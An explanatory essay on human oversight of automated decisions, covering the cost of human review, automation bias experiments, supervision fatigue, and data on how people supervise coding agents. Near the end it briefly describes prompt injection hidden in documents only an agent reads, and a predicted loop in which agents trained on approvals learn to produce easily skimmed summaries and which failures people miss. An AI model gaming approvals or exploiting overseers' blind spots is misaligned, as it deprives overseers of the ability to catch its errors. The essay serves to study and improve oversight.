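| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was slightly less accurate than letting the AI decide alone, mainly because people trusted their own judgement too much when the AI was confident and usually right. Referring only the uncertain statements to people was more accurate than either, but the advantage of doing so has since shrunk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would still do better on 13.9% of statements, but by so little that selective referral would barely improve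 on full automation. They measure only accuracy, which gives no extra weight to the errors that hurt people most.

### What a dollar figure leaves out

The formula adds up losses that fall on different people. The agency pays the $20, while people like Dana bear most of the $5,000. An agency that considers only its own budget could choose HOOTL even when review would reduce the total cost. The losses are also uneven. They average $100 per case, but 98 people in 100 lose nothing and two lose $5,000 each.

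The dollar value assigned to a harm can itself be unfair. If an official values a week of wrongful detention by the wages lost, that week counts for less when the detainee is poor. The food assistance simulation counts a dollar wrongly withheld from a family the same as a dollar overpaid, and excludes errors of $56 or less. Chohlas-Wood notes that the simulation doesn't measure wrongful denials or delays, and warns that extra checks could slow approvals.

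Some rights don't depend on the result. A claimant may be entitled to have a person consider their explanation before the state takes their money. If the caseworker listens and reaches the same decision as the software, the review appears in the formula only as a $20 cost. Chiodo and colleagues similarly say that a person's contribution is sometimes moral rather than computational, because law or morality requires a human to answer.

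Measuring the detection rate also requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a hiring tool whose supplier defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer must accept that definition, so two people could disagree about whether the reviewer missed an error.

It therefore makes sense to determine first which decisions need a person as a matter of right, then use the formula for the others and for staffing. An agency that can't agree on a value for L can calculate the value at which its choice would change. In the example, the reviewer who catches a fifth of errors becomes worthwhile if a wrong decision costs more than $7,450, but a reviewer who catches none isn't worth paying for at any value of L.

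### How different kinds of human involvement fail

Chiodo and colleagues help explain why detection rates could differ between systems that all have a "human in the loop". They use computability theory, the study of what machines can compute in principle, to model the person as an outside source that the machine can consult. A consultation counts as real only if the person's answer can change the set of possible results.

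This gives three set-ups, shown here with Dana's debt:

| Set-up | What the caseworker does | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Accepts or stops the €600 figure | Automation bias, fatigue, or too little confidence or authority to stop the machine |
| Endpoint action | Chooses between several possible figures at the end | Confusing or incomplete output, a poor interface, too little time, and no backup for a single judgement |
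| Involved interaction | Answers a series of questions, such as when Dana did the work, that shape the calculation | Unclear roles, tiredness, biases that build up, and many small answers that barely affect the result |

Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures by where they start: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Several can combine, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if needed, which they class as trivial monitoring. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for 4.1 seconds. It warned the operator, who had been looking down, only 0.2 seconds before impact, so late that the HOTL calculation would count it as no alarm.

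Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice a problem and makes the machine's intermediate steps easier to follow. They admit it also makes responsibility harder to trace, since the result depends on many human and machine steps.

Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how many errors each set-up catches. Involved interaction also takes longer. If it raised the cost of a review from $20 to $60, the reviewer would have to catch more than 90% of errors for it to be a better choice than a $20 review that catches half. The extra $40 could be worthwhile for a decision about someone's liberty but hard to justify for each of thousands of small debts.

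### Whether a required approver oversees the AI

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process that uses AI and able to step in to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a person does not oversee the AI merely by giving an approval the process requires, because oversight comes from outside the process and the approver is part of it.

This affects how they read European law. The GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions seems to require a person in the decision process, and someone who approves everything without checking could meet that requirement on paper. The AI Act requires effective oversight, so they think a well-run human-over-the-loop system may protect people better. The invented figures illustrate the possible difference, at $66.75 a case for the supervisor with an alarm and $120 for the approver who never looks.

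However, an approver can also do what an overseer does. A trained caseworker who reads Dana's payslips and rejects the debt has monitored the software, stepped in and prevented harm. This is a real check even though the debt needed the caseworker's approval to proceed. That requirement also protects Dana in a way that supervision doesn't, because she keeps her money if nobody has time to look.

Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. They also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a broader framework that judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. One of its examples of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on a single patient. By that standard, an approver is overseeing the AI if they catch half of its errors, but not if they catch none.

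Reviewing an AI system's conversations after they end doesn't guarantee good oversight. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's past conversations with students. They remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface.

The reply works as a point about definitions, but Baum and Laux are right about a practical danger. An approver who has to keep the queue moving has a reason not to check closely, and may come to assess cases the way the software does. Where approvers are the only realistic overseers, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person at a higher level and showing approvers where their judgements differ from independent benchmarks. In Dana's agency, someone who doesn't share the caseworkers' targets could recheck a random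 sample of the debts they approved and rejected. The rechecks would also give the agency the estimates of d and f it needs to work out whether the caseworkers' reviews are worth their cost.

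## Experiments on people who approve or reject AI recommendations

An agency that hasn't measured its own reviewers has to guess how many wrong decisions they will catch and how many right ones they will overturn. Experiments can inform that guess because the researcher chooses the cases, often knows the right answers, and can compare people who see the AI's advice with people who don't, and sometimes with the AI alone.

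### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Green (2022) describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. A caseworker who has Dana's payslips on the desk and still approves the €600 debt makes an error of commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission if the software overlooks a claimant who is owed money and the caseworker assumes the file is fine because it wasn't flagged.

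Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Its effects are easy to miss in an agency's statistics. Suppose caseworkers reject most false debts against claimants they sympathise with and approve most false debts against everyone else. Their average detection rate might look acceptable even though the other claimants get almost no protection.

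People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. It leads reviewers to reject correct recommendations.

### Risk scores for defendants awaiting trial

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a June 2018 experiment in which 554 online workers in the United States predicted how likely arrested people were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants, drawn from a pool of 500 who had all been released before trial, so the researchers knew what each had done. About 250 workers saw only the profiles. The other 300 or so also saw a risk score that the researchers had built from five facts about each defendant. The score was about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

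Workers predicted the probability that a defendant would break the terms of release, in steps of 10%. The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.75, while a prediction of 0% scores 1 if the defendant complies and 0 if they don't.

| | People alone | People who saw the score | Score alone |
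|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Compliant defendants wrongly predicted to break the terms | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

People were more accurate with the score than without it, but less accurate than the score alone. Out of 1,000 defendants who would have complied, the score alone would wrongly mark 101 as likely to break the terms, while people using the score would wrongly mark 148. A court that will always have a judge should compare the first two columns. An agency choosing between HITL and HOOTL should compare the last two, where adding a human appears to reduce accuracy.

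Workers departed from the score in 59% of their predictions. Only 24% of workers were more accurate than the score over their 25 defendants, and 64% were less accurate. More confident workers tended to perform worse, and workers' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the cases they saw.

The errors differed by race. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, predictions moved 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Workers raised the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. They seemed to adjust scores because of criminal records and similar facts, which differed by race on average, rather than because of race itself. The score already took those records into account, so the workers were counting them twice. A caseworker could easily count Dana's irregular shifts twice in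 the same way.

Later that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting a score. Some improved people's performance, but under all of them people misjudged the score's accuracy and did not rely on it more when it performed better.

Better predictions may not lead to better decisions either. A judge deciding on release has to weigh risk against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, worry that a risk score draws attention to risk and away from those other aims. According to Green, experiments with judges, law students and laypeople suggest that this happens. A reviewer affected this way could pass an accuracy test and still detain too many people.

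### Civil servants and police officers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, to look for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people defer to machines in particular, the algorithm's prediction should have persuaded more participants than the expert's, but it did not.

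People deferred to a machine no more than they did to an expert, which is a narrower result than "no automation bias" suggests. A caseworker could still approve a false debt against Dana on the word of either one.

The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. But when the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. If it's right, officials may become less alert as the scandal fades from memory.

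In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition. The researchers see some promise in this, because an officer with good judgement may reject a faulty recommendation. However, the same tendency would lead officers with poor judgement to reject sound advice.

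### Professionals working with a discriminatory AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on people from the relevant professions, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

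The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from an AI the researchers called "fair", which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

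*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that participants mostly made their own choices rather than following the AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

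The Commission has described this result in two ways, both accurate. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed it equally often whether or not it was fair. The combination is worse than either alone. The generic AI still changed the overseers' choices, even though they ignored most of its advice. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI. A small influence on every choice was enough, because the participants who resisted the AI did not single out its discriminatory recommendations.

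It's hard to turn this into a detection rate, because whether a reviewer caught an error or spoiled a correct decision depends on what the organisation wants. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%, on data that the researchers had also used to build the models), so rejecting its advice to hire a man might have both prevented discrimination and lost money. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

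In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, personal preferences affected people's choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Participants kept their biases when an AI advised them, but the AI didn't increase their effect. Gaudeul and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these measurements support, which is that participants showed selective adherence by following the generic AI more when it shared their preferences.

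### Whether people and AI do better together

The pattern in Green and Chen's table is common. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covering 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions. The combination tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

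That second result is a problem for HITL because agencies usually buy software that they expect to be more accurate than their staff at the task, and adding a person tended to lower accuracy in those conditions. The experiments date from before mid-2023, but Agarwal and colleagues found the same thing in their fact-checking study with GPT-4o. As models improve, there will be fewer tasks at which the reviewer alone is more accurate than the software.

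An average like this counts all errors equally, whereas the HITL formula weights them by the harm they do. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to doubt that review improves accuracy, but it gives much less evidence about whether review prevents the worst outcomes.

### When wrong advice is rare

Severe but unlikely harm raises a further problem, because people seem to get worse at finding things that rarely appear. The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

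If reviewers behave the same way, a fall in the error rate brings less benefit than it appears to:

| | Half of decisions wrong | One in a hundred wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 decisions | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 35 | 3 |

Errors become 50 times rarer, but those the reviewer misses become only about 12 times rarer. A matrix would reflect the lower likelihood of errors but not the reviewer's lower detection rate.

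In a follow-up published in 2007, Wolfe and co-workers traced the effect to the volunteers' criterion. The volunteers could still tell a tool from other objects about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This isn't simply carelessness, because someone who expects nearly every file to be correct will also wrongly reject fewer correct ones. That may be a sensible trade for small debts, but it is a bad one for the death register, where each missed error does far more harm.

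Screening baggage images differs greatly from reviewing benefit files, and the volunteers had no AI advice to accept or reject. A caseworker who can look up a fact, such as whether a claimant has phoned since their recorded death, may not show the effect at all. But the finding is a good reason to distrust tests in which errors are common. An agency that tested its caseworkers on a batch of debts, half of them false, would probably learn how well they can detect errors rather than how many they will detect in routine work.

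### Remedies for reviewers

Reasonable evidence supports asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. A caseworker would work out what Dana owes from her file, write it down, and only then see the software's €600. Green cites two experiments, one of them his own with Chen, in which prompting people to decide first improved results. This takes longer, since the caseworker has to do the whole case instead of checking the software's answer. Caseworkers could save time by working out their own figure first only when the debt is large.

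Explanations have been less effective. In the experiments Green reviews, they didn't help people make better use of predictions, and they sometimes increased trust in recommendations that were wrong. One study found that people trusted a system more even when the explanation had nothing to do with how it worked. Another found that showing people the inner workings of a model made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Explanations didn't change the Dutch police officers' trust. The Joint Research Centre's professionals could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but most still followed their own preferences.

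One reason may be that an explanation describes how the software reached its answer but gives the reviewer nothing to check it against. "Reported wages exceed declared income" is a good explanation of Dana's debt, but her payslips would show that it's false.

Warnings and training help only to a limited extent. The professionals with the generic AI knew that it could lead them to discriminate, but its advice still skewed their choices. Green reports that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the machine's output. The EU AI Act sensibly emphasizes awareness of automation bias, but this probably won't do much by itself.

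Accountability looks more promising, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and co-workers found that volunteers on a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The benefit probably depends on what people have to answer for, since a daily target makes a caseworker accountable for speed instead.

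Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. It might prevent some careless overrides, but it also makes approving easier than overriding, which gives a tired caseworker one more reason to approve a doubtful debt. An agency could correct the imbalance by also requiring written reasons for a random sample of approvals.

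Seeded errors are wrong decisions that a manager plants in the queue to see whether reviewers notice. They keep errors from seeming rare and let the manager measure the detection rate directly. None of the experiments on AI advice described here tried them, but Wolfe's follow-up tested a similar method. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep a good threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. A benefits agency could run similar sessions using old cases whose outcomes it knows. If it plants errors in the live queue instead, it has to make sure that none can take effect when a reviewer approves it.

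### What short tasks with volunteers leave out

Green and Chen's workers earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. Half of them finished within 12 minutes, spending less than 30 seconds on average on each of the 25 defendants. Their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. A judge has more at stake, more training and usually more time, but a caseworker with three hundred files may have about as little time as these workers did.

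The larger gap is in what the reviewers could find out. The workers saw the five facts behind the risk score plus the defendant's race and gender, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw only the information given to the generic AI. Neither group could look for facts the software lacked, and the ability to do so is the main reason to expect a caseworker to catch Dana's debt. The experiments therefore fairly test reviewers who only reread the software's evidence, but they probably understate how well a reviewer who can telephone the employer would do.

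Predicting is also a different task from deciding. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), another study of laypeople recruited online, treats the difference between predicting re-arrest and deciding to incarcerate as a separate research question. An official who departs from a score may disagree with the prediction, or may accept it but think something else matters more, so it would be unfair to count every departure as an error.

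A session of 12 or 25 cases also cannot show how reviewers would behave over a year. They might learn the software's weak points, or they might stop checking after many correct recommendations. The interviewed professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and many real officials get none either.

The Dutch experiments show that these gaps can change a result, since selective adherence appeared in one sample but not among the civil servants. But officials may not always do better than volunteers. Even the police officers, who were professionals judging a realistic system, preferred advice that agreed with them. Experiments with volunteers are better for identifying which errors to look for than for predicting how often officials will make them.

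### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that nearly all assume abilities that people lack.

A ban on solely automated decisions does little if an agency can comply by having an official sign off on whatever the software recommends. Discretion lets officials correct the software, but in most of the studies Green reviews, people use it badly. Policies that require meaningful involvement expect reviewers to have the authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant evidence. In experiments, authority and understanding haven't reliably improved decisions, and it is hard to consider all the evidence impartially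 after the software's recommendation has influenced one's judgment. Green also points to an older irony of automation, that agencies adopt software because it outperforms their staff and then rely on the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green also objects that a policy promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt software that an agency shouldn't use at all, even if the reviewers are excellent. When something goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame the official who approved the decision, although they, not the official, chose the system. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using software that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives similar advice.

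He proposes that agencies justify a system before they adopt it. Some uses would be off limits, and Green gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that many scholars and campaigners want banned. For the rest, he offers a grid with different axes from the severity–likelihood matrix:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely algorithmic | Mostly or entirely human, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |
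| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely human, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Entirely human |

For Green, severity still matters because higher stakes raise the standard an algorithm must meet to count as trustworthy. But unlike in most of the published matrices, a severe harm doesn't automatically call for a reviewer. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, Green would remove the algorithm instead of adding a person to watch it.

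An agency that wants to combine the two would need evidence that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laypeople, who are quick and cheap to recruit, then testing practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring overrides once the system is in use. The agency would publish its case, and a democratic body would have to approve it, which for a city department could be the city council. A national agency could invite public comments and respond to them, as US agencies do when they make regulations.

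One objection to Green is that his evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges a study in which staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors, and the Dutch civil servants showed neither of the biases the researchers looked for. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's finding that human-AI combinations gain when people outperform the AI on their own also suggests that review can work where officials know something important that the software doesn't. These results are a reason to test each arrangement, which Green also wants. He calls the limits of improved oversight an open empirical question, and he rejects simply removing the human.

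A claimant's right to be heard is harder to fit into Green's scheme, because that right doesn't depend on whether caseworkers improve accuracy. Green recognises that individual justice can require human judgement, and in his grid he reserves high-discretion decisions mainly for people. But Dana's debt involves a factual mistake and little discretion, so under the grid an algorithm might decide her case.

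The evidence he asks for is also hardest to get where the harm is severe and unlikely. Suppose one death-register match in a thousand is wrong. To watch reviewers handle just 50 wrong matches, an agency would have to put about 50,000 cases through its experiment. It could plant extra errors to save time, but reviewers who see more errors may detect a larger share of them, so the experiment could overstate how well they would do in practice. For decisions like these, a laboratory test could show that reviewers perform very badly, but it would be hard to show that they perform well enough. The agency would have to rely more on later monitoring and on safeguards that work when the reviewer misses an error, such as a delay before payments stop and a letter to the claimant's address.

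## Studies of people who supervise AI and intervene

A human-in-the-loop approver is given each case to decide, whereas a human-over-the-loop supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act before the decision does harm. Researchers studied the supervisor's job in power stations, cockpits and chemical plants long before AI was used to recover benefit debts.

### Attention and skill in automated plants

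*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants, is the best-known account of people supervising automation. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this removes the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder.

Drawing on experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

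Skills also fade without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring a plant may run it like a beginner, but has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators, who would never have run a plant by hand as the first generation had. A benefits agency could have the same problem. A supervisor who used to calculate debts would probably recognise when two months' wages had been paid in one, but someone hired after the software arrived may never have calculated a debt.

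Bainbridge had also described the irony Green raises, that people are asked to check a machine that outperforms them, and called it "an impossible task". A monitor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Dana's supervisor might see a normal number and total value of debts this month and have no reason to open her file.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Bainbridge's paper was an argument built on other people's research. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and co-workers tested part of it by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it took on later stages of a task (from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or did more of the work within a stage. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and a positive figure means that the measure rose with automation:

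| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Recovery seemed to suffer most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, where the correlation was −0.90. For Dana's agency, that would be the step from displaying a wage mismatch to proposing a €600 debt. But that figure came from only two studies, and most of the 18 studies had students as participants.

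Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation harms operators' performance when the automation fails. They studied licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station and didn't find the expected harm. The crews' awareness improved with more automation. The researchers concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

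Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. It guided crews through test procedures, and what broke was a valve in the plant. A working aid could easily help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that:

- the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were
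- the study had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference
- the crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

The objection about the valve matters most for HOTL. Dana's supervisor has to notice that the software's answer is wrong, which the nuclear crews never had to do, so the crews' good results are weak evidence that the supervisor would do well. But the evidence on the other side comes mostly from students doing short tasks, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work. That evidence justifies testing how supervisors cope with a failure, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many errors they will miss.

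### Takeover times in automated driving

Studies of self-driving cars provide the clearest measurements of how long a person takes to intervene. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Bo Zhang and co-workers pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in that time.

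Takeover times vary widely between drivers. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took over when there was no emergency. The fastest needed about two seconds and the slowest about 26, enough time to travel 700 metres. A five-second warning would therefore be enough for only some drivers. The operator of the Uber test car had 0.2 seconds, so by then being allowed to take control was of almost no use to her.

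A driver who is touching the controls may still not understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on how much partial automation distracts drivers, with some studies reporting that drivers look away from the road much more often.

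Designers of other systems should compare the time a person needs to respond with the time the system allows. Bainbridge thought a person could shut down a plant manually if the plant could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic.

### How people supervise coding agents

Many people now supervise AI agents without having trained for it. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a program also has to watch what it does to their files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, though users can let it approve actions automatically. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests. Like any low override rate, this could mean that users have stopped reading the requests or that the requests are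 nearly always fine.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used its agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It found that Claude Code users both approved more and interrupted more as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
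| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, from approving each step (human-in-the-loop) to watching for trouble (human-over-the-loop). Users make this choice themselves, and the data don't show whether they assess the severity or likelihood of harm before making it.

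Users interrupted the agent for several reasons, so the extra interruptions can't be treated as a count of errors caught. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Anthropic didn't measure how many harmful actions users missed, so the detection rate is unknown for both groups.

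Most turns are too short for attention to fade, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. A 45-minute turn is longer than the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought a person could keep watching an uneventful display. A user who looks only when such a turn ends is doing asynchronous oversight.

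Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The model classified 0.8% of all the actions, or roughly 8,000, as irreversible.

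Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful because nobody has to be watching at the right moment, but it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right times. Dana's software had a clear wage record and a simple calculation, so it might have detected no uncertainty to report.

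Claude Code's newer "auto mode" lets the agent work without constant human approval. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison called this a better solution than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that in 11% of cases it would not have prevented the action. He worried more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A supervisor may find such an attack hard to spot, because the instructions could be in a document that only the agent has opened.

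Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells these agents and has an interest in light rules, but the experiments on attention support its view that constant approval can add work without adding much safety. Singapore's checkpoints, which reserve approval for actions such as payments and deletions, are a sensible compromise.

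It is unclear whether coders' habits would be safe in other kinds of work. A programmer can run the code to see if it works, but a benefits supervisor has no quick test to show whether Dana owes €600. Anthropic acknowledges that moving from approval to monitoring may be slower where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in October 2026, looks more closely at supervision as a job. It covers eight tutors on a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The course generated 2,493 interactions, so the tutors could skip most of them. Their oversight was also asynchronous, so it came too late to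 help the student in the conversation.

The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. By the first workshop, the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. They could manage the workload, but one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

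| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| An inbox with feedback on tutors' comments | Tutors valued it but wanted feedback more often |
| One update to the assistant based on their comments | Tutors wanted continuous updates |
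| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to correct specific problems, but students couldn't reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Tutors made little use of it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |

The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and eight people are too few for statistical tests. The study also measured how the work felt to the tutors, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. It can't show that a filter or a sharing page makes supervision more effective.

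Its most useful finding for other organisations is that the tutors disagreed about what the assistant should do, such as whether to give a struggling student a strong hint or a weak one. They noticed that their feedback was contradictory and asked for a common standard. The researchers conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to set it. Dana's agency would need to set a standard for "unreasonable" debts before it asked supervisors to cancel them. Otherwise, whether Dana keeps her money could depend on which supervisor is on duty.

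### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

In a 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that current AI agents weaken the attention, judgement and knowledge people need to supervise them. The paper presents no new data, so it helps to distinguish the evidence it cites from its predictions.

Some of that evidence concerns people supervising agents, and it supports the claim that supervisors take shortcuts. In one interview study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other developers have described the work as stultifying. Much of the evidence that skills decline, however, comes from people who use AI to do a task. One such study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.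 None of the studies Mitchell and colleagues describe followed supervisors of agents for months and found that they caught fewer errors over time.

Mitchell and colleagues predict that AI training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of good performance, and a tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers train the next version of an agent on those approvals, it will produce more such summaries, and supervisors will check even less. The agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss, they suggest. They call this loop "potential", which seems right. Each step is plausible, and they cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but nobody has shown the whole loop operating in a deployed agent.

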